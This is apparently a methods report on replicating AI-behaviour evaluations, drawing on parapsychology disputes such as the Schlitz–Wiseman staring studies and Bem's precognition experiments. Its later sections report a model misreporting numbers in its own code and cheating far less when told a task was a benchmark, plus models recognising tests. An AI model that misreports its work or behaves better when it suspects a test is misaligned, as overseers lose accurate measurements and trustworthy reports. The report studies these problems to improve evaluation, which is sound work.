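With 200 runs, most of the published difference is luck, and a second team that repeats the prompt will probably find a much smaller one. With 20,000 runs, almost none of it is luck, and a second team will get nearly the same number, but the average difference over all prompts is still zero. Larger samples even make the selection worse, because the team becomes better at finding the prompt that is least like the others.

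The published comparison is correct for that one prompt. To claim that one version is more honest in general, the team has to include the other prompts, for which it already has data. With 200 runs per version on each of the 20 prompts, the average difference will usually be close to zero, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points.

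## Whether the experimenter shapes the result

Two researchers can follow the same plan, report every session and analyse the data in the same way, and still get different results. Parapsychologists call this an experimenter effect when the result seems to depend on who ran the study. In the Psi Encyclopedia's *Experimenter Effects in Psi Research*, John Palmer calls the lead researcher's identity the best single predictor of how a psi experiment turns out. Similarly, a safety researcher and a developer who test the same coding assistant may find different rates of false reports, each close to what the tester expected.

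### Three joint studies of staring

In surveys, between 68% and 94% of people say they have felt that someone was staring at them and turned round to find they were right. Richard Wiseman, a sceptic, had tested whether people can sense being stared at and found no effect, while Marilyn Schlitz, a parapsychologist who accepts psi, had found one. *Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* (1997) describes the experiment they ran together at Wiseman's laboratory in 1995.

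Each experimenter greeted 16 participants, one at a time, and attached electrodes to their fingers to measure electrodermal activity, the electrical changes in the skin that accompany arousal. The experimenter then went to a room about 20 metres away and watched the participant over a one-way video link. The experimenter concentrated on the participant in 16 half-minute trials and directed attention elsewhere in another 16. The participants read bland magazines and didn't know the order of the trials.

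Schlitz and Wiseman later repeated the comparison at Schlitz's laboratory with 35 participants each. The effect sizes in the table are z scores divided by the square root of the number of participants.

| Study | Experimenter | Participants | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Wiseman's laboratory | Schlitz | 16 | 0.50 | .04 |
| | Wiseman | 16 | 0.11 | .64 |
| Second, Schlitz's laboratory | Schlitz | 35 | 0.33 | .05 |
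| | Wiseman | 35 | 0.07 | .69 |

In *Of two minds*, Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues (2006) call these results evidence of experimenter effects. But a significant result for one experimenter and a non-significant one for the other doesn't show that the experimenters' effects differ, just as Bem's separate results for women and men didn't show a difference between the sexes. When Wiseman and Schlitz compared their participants directly in the first study, the difference wasn't significant (p = .17). The effect sizes from the second study imply a p-value for the difference between about .10 and .28, depending on whether the two effects had the same sign.

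It is unclear whether Schlitz's second result agreed with the first. In the first study, Schlitz's participants were more aroused during the staring. Roe (2016), in *Experimenter as Participant*, reports that they were less aroused in the second, but Palmer, who had asked Schlitz, calls the direction unclear. The tests were two-sided, so an effect in either direction could count as a success. If both effects went the same way, Stouffer's method gives a combined Z of 2.8, and a result that large would occur by chance about once in 200 tries. If they went opposite ways, the combined Z is almost exactly zero.

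The third study separated greeting the participant from staring at them, which each experimenter had always done together. The Parapsychological Association's *Proceedings of Presented Papers* (2005) describes the design. One experimenter greeted the participant and attached the electrodes. The two experimenters then opened an envelope that named who would stare, so the greeter couldn't know this in advance and the participant never learned it. The effect should have depended on who greeted the participant if Schlitz's manner with people had produced the earlier results, and on who stared if her staring had produced them.

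They tested 100 people, about 25 in each combination, in a soundproofed steel chamber. Each person got a score that would average zero if staring had no effect.

| | Schlitz stared | Wiseman stared |
|---|---|---|
| Schlitz greeted | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Wiseman greeted | −0.09 | −0.03 |

The standard error of each average is about 0.2, so all four are consistent with zero. Neither the greeter (p = .50) nor the starer (p = .64) made a detectable difference. But only 25 of the 100 participants had Schlitz as both greeter and starer, as in the earlier studies, and a sample of that size has only about a 38% chance of detecting an effect as large as the second study's.

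### Chance, fraud, handling or psi

Chance could explain all three studies. Both of Schlitz's successes were close to the .05 threshold, and the larger study with better equipment found nothing. A critic writing for the Center for Inquiry (2000), a sceptics' organisation, mentions that Wiseman had suggested unreported failures as an explanation for positive results in another context. Unreported failures can't explain the joint studies, because each experimenter knew about every session.

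Ordinary error is also possible. Wiseman and Schlitz had to correct their first conference paper because they had transferred one participant's data wrongly. They argued that a fault in the equipment or procedure should have affected both experimenters' participants equally. That is a good argument unless the fault depended on something only one of them did. They also admitted that their design didn't rule out fraud, since one of them could have replaced a participant's readings with false ones. They saw no sign of this, and both took copies of all the data at the end of each day to make tampering harder.

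Many parapsychologists favour an explanation based on how the experimenters treated participants. *Tacit Knowledge in Remote Staring Research* (2005) contains interviews, quoted by Roe, in which Schlitz and Wiseman describe their sessions. Schlitz built a rapport with participants and gave them reasons to expect success. Wiseman was businesslike, and sometimes told them that the experiment sounded weird but they should try it. In the first study, Schlitz's participants also expressed more belief in psi than Wiseman's on a questionnaire they filled in after meeting the experimenter (p = .07).

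Expectations can affect behaviour. Roe describes an experiment by Robert Rosenthal in which 12 students each trained five rats to run a maze. Rosenthal told some students that their rats came from a bright strain and others that theirs came from a dull one, but he had assigned the rats at random. The "bright" rats learned faster, and their trainers handled them more often and more gently.

But gentle handling can make a rat run faster without any unknown ability. A friendly greeting can relax a person for a whole session, but they can't learn from it which half-minutes the experimenter will spend staring. The handling explanation therefore works for the staring studies only if people can already sense a stare. Experiments that deliberately varied the experimenter's manner have had mixed results. One team found better guessing after a friendly introduction than after an abrupt one, while another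 found no benefit from building rapport in an experiment similar to the staring studies.

Some parapsychologists go further and suggest that experimenters unknowingly use their own psi to get the results they want. Palmer thinks this could explain all three staring studies. On this account, Schlitz's psi produced the two successes, and in the third study Wiseman's psi cancelled it because he took part in sessions that Schlitz also helped to run. Yet the 25 sessions in which Schlitz did both the greeting and the staring also showed no effect. The explanation therefore works only if Wiseman's presence when they opened the envelopes was enough to cancel Schlitz's psi.

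This kind of explanation makes a failed replication uninformative. If psi doesn't exist, a sound study by a sceptic has a 95% chance of finding nothing at the usual threshold. If psi exists but the sceptic's own psi suppresses it, the chance is also about 95%. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the failure shouldn't change anyone's opinion. Roe, a parapsychologist, regards experimenter psi without limits as unfalsifiable, since believers could also say that the original experimenter affected another laboratory's results from a distance.

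The claim that the experimenter shapes the result can be tested if it has limits. Two experimenters had tried to train rats to influence a random-number generator. One found a rise in scores and the other a decline. Dick Bierman suspected that the experimenters' psi was responsible, so he ran the generator without any rats and sent each experimenter the results of one run. He predicted that each would see the same pattern as before. Both runs showed a small, non-significant decline, so the prediction failed.

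When a second team can't get a language model to deceive anyone, the first team can make the excuse that the second team isn't skilled at writing prompts. But the first team can share its prompts, and they should work equally well for a sceptic who uses the same model and settings.

### How a researcher cues a model

In the early twentieth century, the horse Clever Hans amazed crowds by tapping out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. As Summerfield and colleagues recount, his trainer was unknowingly showing him when to stop. The performance was repeatable, but someone who didn't know the answer couldn't have given the cue.

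Any cue from a researcher has to reach a text-only model through the prompt, files or tool results, all of which a team can save. Critics can then remove one suspicious phrase at a time and measure what changes, which nobody could do with the trainer's unconscious movements.

Leading wording is the most obvious cue. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested whether models go along with a group that gives a wrong answer. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 0.4% of trials when told it was taking part in a conformity experiment. The rate rose to 46% when the prompt also described the model as someone who "values group harmony highly". Bose points out that this description may work as an instruction to agree. A researcher could add it to give an agent a pleasant personality, without thinking of conformity.

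Wording can change the result even when it doesn't hint at an answer. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes a study of moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. So two teams can get opposite results from the same dilemmas if they label the options differently.

Expectations have more influence when researchers revise a prompt until it "works". Suppose the rate of false reports is spread evenly from 0% to 12% across reasonable wordings. A safety researcher who expects dishonesty keeps revising until a pilot shows a rate above 9%, and a developer who expects honesty keeps revising until it is below 3%. Each needs about four attempts. If their pilots are large enough to measure the rates accurately, the safety researcher will report about 10.5% on average and the developer about 1.5%. Both results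 will replicate when others use the published prompts.

Expectations can also affect scoring. Suppose the old and new versions of an assistant each give 12 clearly false reports and 20 ambiguous ones, such as "the tests should pass now", in 200 runs. A scorer who expects the new version to be more honest might count 14 of the old version's ambiguous reports as false but only 6 of the new version's. The measured rates of false reports would be 13% and 9%, although both versions behaved identically.

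The model's own account can create such an expectation. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer a chance to cheat. The model cheated so rarely and described its work so convincingly that peralice at first thought the grader had flagged runs as cheating by mistake. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

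A judge model has no stake in the result, but it applies the researcher's instructions. Kaplan, for example, decided that a reply which hedged about taking extra resources should count as misaligned. Another researcher might have accepted hedging, and the same judge would have applied that rule just as consistently. The judge's prompt may also reveal what the researcher hopes to find, such as by naming one set of transcripts "new, safer version". A team can test for this by having the judge score identical transcripts under both names. Any systematic difference in the scores must come from the names.

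### Blinding and collaboration

Researchers can reduce these influences by keeping information from the people who could act on it. To get unbiased prompts, a team could ask ten programmers to write requests for bug fixes without telling them that the study is about honesty. The wording would still affect the results, but the programmers wouldn't be tailoring it to the researchers' hypothesis. The team then has to use every prompt that meets criteria it set in advance. If it drops prompts because they "don't work", its expectations will bias the selection.

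In blinded scoring, someone removes the version names and shuffles the transcripts before anyone scores them. This works only if the text doesn't reveal the version. A new version that always writes in bullet points, for example, will be easy to spot. The team can check by asking scorers to guess which version wrote each transcript. With equal numbers of transcripts from two versions, a scorer guessing at random would get 60 or more out of 100 right only about 3% of the time.

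Checking a judge model against people can reveal many of its mistakes, but the usual measure, percentage agreement, is misleading for uncommon behaviours. If 6% of reports are false, a judge that labels every report honest will agree with accurate human scorers 94% of the time. The team should report how many false reports the judge caught and how many honest ones it wrongly flagged, separately for each version of the assistant. The human scorers need to be blind too, and they need to see the code and logs as well as the model's description of them.

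A judge's constant biases largely cancel when two versions are compared, but Kaplan notes an exception for changes that the judge can't detect at all. If a new version starts telling a kind of lie that neither the judge nor the human scorers recognise, blinding won't help, and the judge and the scorers will agree perfectly.

Working together made it harder for Wiseman or Schlitz to blame the other's methods afterwards. Opponents can also agree on the design before they see any data, as believers and sceptics later did in the Transparent Psi Project. Collaboration didn't end the argument about staring, because each side could interpret the third study in its own way. The collaborators suggested that the earlier effects might have been chance or subtle errors, or that a real effect had disappeared because the experimenters were less motivated.

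Researchers can use the third study's design much more effectively with language models. A safety researcher and a developer who disagree about an assistant could write 50 prompts each, run all 100, and each score every transcript without knowing who wrote the prompt. The dispute is about wording if the safety researcher's prompts produce more false reports whoever scores them, and about scoring if the safety researcher finds more false reports in both sets of prompts. Schlitz and Wiseman needed new participants for every combination because a first meeting can't be repeated. Both scorers can read the same transcript, so comparing them needs no extra runs.

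If both sides get the same rate, their opposing expectations probably didn't produce it. They may still share an assumption, such as that users always ask politely, and a result that depends on it will look the same to both.

### Famous experiments in the training data

A language model may also have learned from its training text what researchers expect. That text probably includes many descriptions of classic psychology studies and their results, and Lin warns that items from personality questionnaires may appear in it word for word. A model that gives the usual human answer could be repeating that text.

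Bose tested this with seven experiments and released 41,904 trials. The clearest results came from the one based on Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length. A group of actors first gave the same wrong answer aloud, and about a third of the real participants' answers then followed the group. Bose gave models the textbook task and a disguised version, in which they matched strings of symbols instead of lines. The prompt either named the Asch experiment or presented the task as routine. The table shows how often the models gave the group's wrong answer, with 120 trials in each cell.

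| Model | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | Disguised, not named | Disguised, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |

In some of its conforming replies, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct answer and then said it would follow the group, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. A study that tested only this model would have found far more conformity than Asch found in people if it included the name, and none if it left the name out.

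The prompt named the study, so the experiment doesn't show that models recognise a famous study unaided. The phrase "Asch conformity experiment" might also work as an instruction to conform. When the textbook task came without its name, none of the three models conformed in any of the 120 trials, so if they recognised the task, they didn't act on it. Bose suggests giving a task the wrong name to test whether models are recognising the study or treating its name as an instruction, but hasn't yet done so.

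Naming the experiment didn't have the same effect on every behaviour. Bose ran the other experiments on gpt-oss-120B alone. People tend to prefer a safe option when a choice is described as saving lives, and a gamble when it is described as losing them. The model showed almost no such difference when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but a difference of 62 percentage points when it did. The model never showed the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a bad project because of money already spent, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

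Two of the seven experiments didn't work when transferred to models. In one, Bose asked a model to state a preference and estimate how many others shared it. The "others" were repeated samples from the same model, which agreed with one another much more than people do. This flaw in the comparison group made the model's estimates look far too low.

A disguised version of an experiment can show whether a result depends on familiar details. When the prompt included both the experiment's name and the sentence about group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of textbook trials but only 4% of disguised ones. That drop suggests it was partly relying on the familiar task. However, the Llama models also made more mistakes on the disguised task when working alone, so the two tasks weren't equally difficult. For gpt-oss-120B, the rate fell only from 97% to 86%.

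Disguising an experiment doesn't remove what a model has learned about it in general terms. When Bose replaced the lives saved and lost with an invented situation but still named the experiment, the effect on gpt-oss-120B grew from 62 points to 79. The model can't have been repeating the textbook figure, but it may have learned that such experiments are supposed to show a difference. Bose compared only one textbook situation with one invented situation here, so the increase may come from the particular situations.

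### When a model suspects a test

A model can also detect signs that it is being tested without identifying the specific test. Kaplan cites research by Needham and colleagues showing that models can often tell when they are being tested, and by Chaudhary and colleagues showing that larger models are better at this. Kaplan also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a model behaves as its developers intend (an alignment assessment) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

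Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Knecht and colleagues, whom Kaplan cites, found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In Kaplan's own study, harmful training changed answers to the most test-like questions just as much as answers to the others. Both results make it less likely that a model's suspicion always distorts a test, but Kaplan doesn't rule it out.

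A newer model gives more cause for concern. peralice added a line to one task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an accidental flaw, although it had cheated on almost none of the tasks designed to catch cheating.

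A model that suspects it is being tested could make a measured rate much too low. Suppose a model cheats in 34% of real tasks but in only 7% of tasks it thinks are tests, and it recognises nine out of ten tests. Testers would then measure a rate of about 10%. The first two figures come from peralice's single task and the third is invented, so the example only illustrates how large the error could be.

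None of the remedies for researchers' expectations solves the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested. Prompts written by blinded authors can still look like tests, blinded scorers see only behaviour that this recognition may already have changed, and opponents who work together are still running a test. Disguising a famous experiment may still leave it looking artificial. A researcher also can't blind the model as a doctor blinds a patient with a dummy pill, because the model has to read the prompt, which may itself reveal the test.

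Researchers can make tests less recognisable by replaying real users' requests with real files, and can ask the model afterwards whether the request looked like a test. But a model that conceals its cheating may not answer truthfully. A developer can also compare how often the behaviour occurs in tests and in records of ordinary use. A large gap would suggest that the model behaves differently when tested, but most outside teams can't see those records.

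## What counts as a replication when models change

Every replication differs from the original study in some way, such as its participants, date, software or wording, and if the result doesn't appear, the original researchers can blame any of these changes. Reproducing a result only means rerunning the same materials and analysis to get the same numbers. Replicating it means collecting new data to test the same claim, so the original researchers and the replicators have to agree on what the claim is and which changes it should hold under. Parapsychologists and their critics have argued about this since Bem published his experiments on precognition.

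### Repeating Bem's memory test

Bem's last two experiments reversed an ordinary memory test. Participants saw 48 words for three seconds each and typed as many as they could remember. The computer then picked 24 of the words at random for them to practise. Bem reported that people recalled more of the words they were about to practise. The effect was 0.19 standard deviations in the eighth experiment and 0.42 in the ninth, which added a second practice exercise. He expected the ninth to be among the easiest of his studies to repeat.

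*Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) reports three preregistered attempts to replicate Bem's ninth experiment, each with 50 participants at a different British university. All three used Bem's software. Overall, participants recalled slightly fewer of the words they would later practise than of the words they would not (p = .83 for an effect in Bem's direction), although a sample of 150 was almost certainly large enough to detect an effect the size of his.

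Even these close repeats differed from the original in a few ways. The British teams replaced four American words, such as "pantyhose", with local equivalents, and respelled "yogurt". They also fixed a flaw in the scoring, which made the replications less exact but more informative. In Bem's study, whoever corrected misspelled answers could see which words the participant had practised, while Ritchie and colleagues used scorers who couldn't. Bem said the corrections had made very little difference to his results.

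Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting the Past*, made larger changes. They ran seven experiments with 3,289 people, wrote their own software, and used new word lists in three of the seven because Bem hadn't yet released his. One experiment gave a significant result (p = .04), but seven such tests have a 30% chance of producing at least one even if there is no effect. When they pooled these with Bem's originals and every other attempt they could find, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, not reliably different from zero. They also checked whether the effect depended on the software, the setting or the experimenters' expectations. Of the six characteristics they examined, only whether Bem had run the experiment made a significant difference. His two studies averaged 0.29, compared with 0.02 for everyone else's. An experimenter effect could produce this pattern, but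 so could chance or selective analysis in the original studies.

In 2016 Bem and three colleagues published a much more favourable review. It covered 90 experiments of several kinds, including 69 attempts by other researchers to repeat Bem's. The average effect in those 69 was 0.06, which is small but highly significant. They objected that 87% of the sessions run by Galak's team took place online, outside controlled laboratory conditions. Without the online experiments, the average for the memory test rose from 0.04 to 0.06, which is at the threshold of significance.

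Galak's team anticipated part of this objection. In one online experiment, they had 69 people practise the words before the recall test, as in an ordinary memory study, and 68 of them recalled more of the practised words. The online procedure could therefore detect a real effect of practice. But 2,469 of the online participants were unpaid volunteers who followed a public link, and nobody ran the same check on them.

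The review by Bem and his colleagues counts a repeat as exact only if it used Bem's software unchanged except for translation. Other researchers' exact repeats averaged 0.08 and their modified ones 0.05, a difference that could easily be chance. For the memory test alone the gap looks larger, 0.08 against zero, but the "exact" group seems to include Bem's own two experiments. After seeing the results, the reviewers also split the 90 experiments into ones requiring fast reactions, which averaged 0.11, and slower ones such as the memory test, which averaged 0.03. They suspect that deliberate thinking interferes with psi. That idea may be worth testing on new data, but it can't count as a success for a hypothesis about memory that Bem had called easy to replicate.

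Each of these defences narrows the original claim. If people can sense which words they will practise, the effect should also appear with a new word list and a different program. If it appears only with Bem's software in a laboratory, it may still be real, but the claim is now about that set-up. A claim about a language model narrows in the same way when the researchers who made it say it holds only with their exact prompt.

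### The Transparent Psi Project

In the next large study, researchers tried to settle such arguments before anyone had results to defend. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) describes this repeat of Bem's first experiment, in which students guessed which of two curtains hid an erotic picture. The researchers chose that experiment partly because experiments of its type had the largest average effect in the favourable review.

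The organisers invited researchers who had taken part in the debate, and 15 proponents of Bem's interpretation, including Bem, and 14 opponents joined a panel to review the protocol. After two rounds of changes, the panel agreed that the method was sound and secure against selective analysis. The review took about nine months. It also covered departures from the original, such as testing several people in a room and using different erotic pictures for legal reasons.

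The organisers also wrote a conclusion for every possible outcome into the plan, and the journal accepted the paper before data collection began. They would run four tests after 37,836 erotic trials and, if necessary, again at four later points, up to a maximum of 136,080 trials. One test was whether a confidence interval for the hit rate lay entirely below 51% or entirely above 50%. The other three were Bayes factors with different assumptions about the size of the effect, including the assumption that Bem and two colleagues had defended against Wagenmakers. The organisers would claim support for either side only if all four tests agreed, with each Bayes factor favouring that side by more than 25 to 1.

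Ten laboratories in nine countries collected the data between January 2020 and April 2022. The experiment ran on a central server, which sent the results to a public archive in batches of about five participants. The archive kept every earlier version of the file, so nobody could quietly delete a bad session. Experimenters had to submit a video of a practice session before testing anyone. Two outside researchers audited the conduct of the study, and a third auditor checked the software. The software auditor found that the server had been overwriting its log of who had signed in, but still thought undetected tampering was very unlikely.

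The 2,115 participants found the erotic picture 49.89% of the time. That is about 40 fewer hits than chance predicts in 37,836 trials, whereas Bem's rate of 53.07% would have given nearly 1,200 more than chance. All four tests favoured chance at the first look, so the study stopped. Its design had a more than 95% chance of detecting a true rate of 51%, but if the true rate were 50.2%, it would have wrongly found strong support for chance more than half the time.

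### Objections after the result

Believers could no longer easily blame sceptics for choosing the wrong pictures, as Bem had after an earlier failed replication. Kekecs and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.026) between people's scores on odd-numbered and even-numbered trials. This counts against the objection that some people have psi and others have a negative version of it, so that the two groups cancel out, because people who did well on one set of trials should then have done well on the other. Participants did no better with experimenters who believed more in the paranormal, which counts against the objection that sceptical experimenters suppress the effect, although most of the laboratory leaders did have little belief in the paranormal.

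The Psi Encyclopedia's *Transparent Psi Project* records further criticisms. Patrizio Tressoldi, who had led one of the ten laboratories, argued that researchers should test selected people in states of consciousness that favour psi. That may help them find psi, but Bem had reported his result with ordinary students in an ordinary state. Dean Radin, another parapsychologist, argued that strict recording may disturb the effect, and that exact repeatability is a poor test of subtle psychological effects. But if strict recording removes the effect, no record that would satisfy a sceptic could show it.

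The statistician Andrew Gelman declined to join because preregistration doesn't fix small effects and poor measurements, and because a 5% chance of a significant result by luck would add to the confusion. The final design reduced the risk of falsely supporting precognition to less than 0.02%, so his second reason no longer applied.

A follow-up shows why that threshold was useful. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, used the same procedures in three more parapsychology studies. In the first, participants scored 49.48%, a little below chance. Nobody had predicted this, so the team registered a second study to test it. That study gave 49.65% in 127,000 trials (p = .013), which many fields would accept as a successful replication. The third study gave 50.07% in 217,800 trials. Pooling the second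 and third studies, both registered, gives 49.92%, about one standard error below chance. Walleczek and colleagues think a false positive is the more plausible explanation for the second study's result.

### Agreeing on the outcome beforehand

Two teams that disagree about a coding assistant could use the main idea without spending nine months on it. Before either collects new data, they would write down the model version, the prompts, the changes both regard as irrelevant, and what each will conclude from every possible result. Either team could still propose a new condition afterwards, but readers would see that it was new.

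They also need to agree on the smallest difference that matters, as the psi panel did when it accepted 51%. Otherwise a small study that finds nothing significant will look like a refutation. Suppose the original team says a new version gives false reports in 3% of runs instead of 6%. Detecting that difference takes about 750 runs of each version. If both versions actually give false reports in 4.5% of runs, it takes about 6,700 runs of each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point advantage for the new version. That many runs would not have been feasible for most psychologists, but it is for many studies of language models.

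### Five prompting techniques, retested

In June 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues carried out one of the broader sets of replications in language model research, testing five published claims about how the wording around a question affects the quality of the answer. They tested six models that were current at the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, on 750 reasoning tasks that they had checked by hand for errors.

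| What the prompt adds | Original claim | Average change in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy improves by 36% | 0% |
| An expert role for the model | Better answers in 48.5% of cases | +1% |
| A biography of an educated or uneducated user | Worse answers for uneducated users | −1% with either biography |
| An emotional cue | Performance improves by 115% | +1% |
| The question, repeated | Accuracy rises by about 2.7% | Significant gains for the Llama 3 models only |

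Almost none of the gains were significant, but this doesn't show that the original studies were wrong. The step-by-step instruction is the clearest example. In the 2022 study, it led models to write out their reasoning before answering. Many newer models did this anyway, so the instruction couldn't add much. GPT-4o wrote an average of 531 characters without the instruction and 931 with it, and its accuracy hardly changed. The original finding may therefore have been true of 2022 models, while the advice people drew from it had gone out of date.

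That explanation doesn't cover the older GPT-3.5, which often answered without showing its reasoning and still didn't gain from the instruction. Repeating the question had helped GPT-3.5 in the original study but did not significantly help it in 2024. Both tests used a model with the same name, so chance or the different tasks are more likely explanations, although the model behind the name may also have changed.

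The retest used temperature zero, so it provides little evidence about how often sampled answers would be right. It also had modest power to detect small effects. If a model gets 80% of 750 tasks right, a test that compares the two totals has about a one in four chance of detecting a gain of 2.7 points. Comparing the answers question by question would have been more sensitive, but the published tests apparently didn't do this. Low power can't explain the absence of large effects, since a test on 750 tasks would almost always detect a gain of ten points.

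The bigger difficulty is that both the tasks and most of the models were new. To find out why an effect disappeared, a team needs to change them separately, by running the old model on the new tasks and the new model on the old tasks. If the old model shows the effect on both sets of tasks, the models differ. If the effect appears only with the old tasks, it probably depends on something about them, perhaps even their errors. Vaugrante's team found punctuation problems in 10.9% of the questions in one widely used set.

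### How far a finding carries

Researchers don't agree on names for these kinds of repeat. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, use "replicability" for getting the same results from the same data, code and model, which others call reproduction. They use "robustness" for getting similar findings from the same data with a different model, version or prompt. The distinction is useful because a result can pass one test and fail the other. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also argue that with language models even replicability, the stricter test, should be probabilistic, so that a rerun succeeds if it recovers the same distribution of results.

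A finding can fail to carry over at any of five levels, and the failures mean different things.

| What the second team changes | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|
| Only the random draws | The first result was luck, or the second sample was too small |
| The prompt or tasks | The behaviour depends on particular wording or content |
| The training seed | The behaviour belongs to one trained copy of the model |
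| The version | The developer's changes removed the behaviour |
| The model family | The behaviour depends on one developer's data or methods |

It makes sense to start at the top, by drawing a fresh sample from the original model with the original prompt. If a team skips this step, a failure on another company's model could mean any of the five.

Outsiders can rarely test the third level because they would need several models trained identically except for the random seed, and companies usually release only one. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that models trained on the same data from different seeds can behave measurably differently. Even a perfectly measured rate for the released model may therefore not hold for others trained the same way.

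An effect may have the same direction across model families but differ in size. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, had three models play the participants in a study of news headlines, some of which carried a label rating their accuracy. The labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Google's Gemma 2 and 16.8% for Meta's Llama 3.2. All three models showed an effect of the labels, so its existence replicated, but the human estimate of its size would have been too low for Llama 3.2 by a factor of more than 50. This difference can't be attributed to model family alone, because the Llama model was also much the smallest.

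### One name, several models

A team may switch model versions without knowing it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model played the user in 20-turn conversations, and graders marked harmful replies, such as treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as suggesting outside support. The balance between the two reversed between tests in August and October 2025, although both used the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest.

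The word "latest" in the name means that OpenAI may replace the model behind it. Still, the evidence that the model changed is weaker than the word "reversal" suggests. The August conversations came from SpiralBench, the automated test that Kirgis and colleagues adapted, so the model may not have been the only difference. Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 conversations in each of their own conditions. Kaplan notes that neither this study nor similar ones reports how small a change it could have detected. A null test within the same week would have shown how much of the reversal could be noise.

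The way researchers access a model can also affect whether a finding replicates. Kirgis and colleagues sent the same opening prompts to ChatGPT-4o through the website and through the API, the channel that other software uses. OpenAI offers the API version so that people can evaluate the chat model. Yet harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API, and the website version suggested outside help 40 times as often. A researcher who used one channel to check a finding from the other could report a failed replication even on the same day.

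Some changes are too large for sampling noise to explain. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. On the same questions, the March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. According to Kaplan, the two rates at which a version changed its answer when asked again were 2.8% and 7.0%, far too low to account for the 33-point drop. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to, so the drop doesn't show that the model had simply become worse at arithmetic.

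A replication can also fail because the model has improved. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often models try to persuade people of harmful things. Google changed the available Gemini model twice while the researchers were designing the test. On some of the most extreme topics, including physical violence, the newest version of Gemini 2.5 Pro made attempts about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. A repeat of the test on the newest version would fail to find the original behaviour, but the original report would still be correct.

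### Retired models and open-weight baselines

When a company withdraws a model, nobody outside it can draw another sample. Critics can still rescore the saved transcripts, but they can't find out whether a rate of 6% was due to chance or whether a different prompt would have changed it. In psychology, the Transparent Psi Project could repeat Bem's experiment with other students and treat them as members of the same population. A newer model is a less convincing substitute for a retired one, because the developer has deliberately changed it.

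Models whose weights are public avoid this problem, since anyone can keep a copy. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera make them central to their method for this reason, and cite supporting work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who had models label the same texts repeatedly over several months. The models' labels varied more from run to run than those of human coders, except for labels from a version of Llama installed on the researchers' own computers, which varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add that the comparison was uneven because it compared several models with a single pool of workers.

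Researchers studying a commercial model can also test a stored open model as a fixed reference. Suppose a commercial assistant's rate of false reports rises from 6% in August to 12% in October. If the open model goes from 5% to 10% with the same prompts, something other than the assistant has probably changed. The judge model is a likely cause, since it may also be a commercial service that its developer has updated. If the open model stays at 5%, the most likely cause is a change in the assistant itself. This comparison works best if the open model makes false reports often enough for a change in scoring to show up. The team should also have one judge score the August and October transcripts together, in shuffled order.

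Testing an open model can't replicate a claim about a commercial one. If both models give false reports, the finding extends beyond one company's product, but accurate reports from the open model are no evidence against the original result. The original team can help by naming a dated version of the commercial model, where the company offers one, and by inviting a second team to sample it before the company withdraws it. Two laboratories with the same prompts and a working model can collect their data in an afternoon, whereas the Transparent Psi Project took more than two years to collect its data.

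## Standards matched to the type of claim, with a worked study

The table gives this report's proposed minimum standards for existence, rate, comparison and general claims. They are separate because a single standard would either suppress sound warnings or accept weak generalisations. Each column adds to the requirements in the column to its left.

| | Existence | Rate | Comparison | General | Reason |
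|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds and records | Transcript, tool log and settings; the seed if the service offers one | Every output | Seeds not used in the pilot | No addition | Anyone can rescore saved outputs, even after a company withdraws the model |
| Temperature | Any, if stated | The setting that users get | The same in both conditions | The users' setting for each model | Rates change with temperature |
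| Prompts and samples | One run | One prompt, with enough runs for a useful interval | Enough of both to detect the smallest difference that matters | At least 50 prompts from several sources | Extra runs of one prompt reveal nothing about other prompts |
| Controls | A check that no instruction asked for the behaviour | No addition | A matched prompt that differs in one respect, and a null test | The same controls for every model | Something else may have caused the result |
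| Scoring | A person compares the transcript with the log | Misses and false alarms, measured on a sample | Scorers don't know the condition | A second set of scorers | More runs don't correct a scoring error |
| Preregistration | None | Scoring and stopping rules fixed before the counted runs | A public, dated plan | A plan that lists every model and source of prompts | A team could otherwise pick the rule that suits its data |
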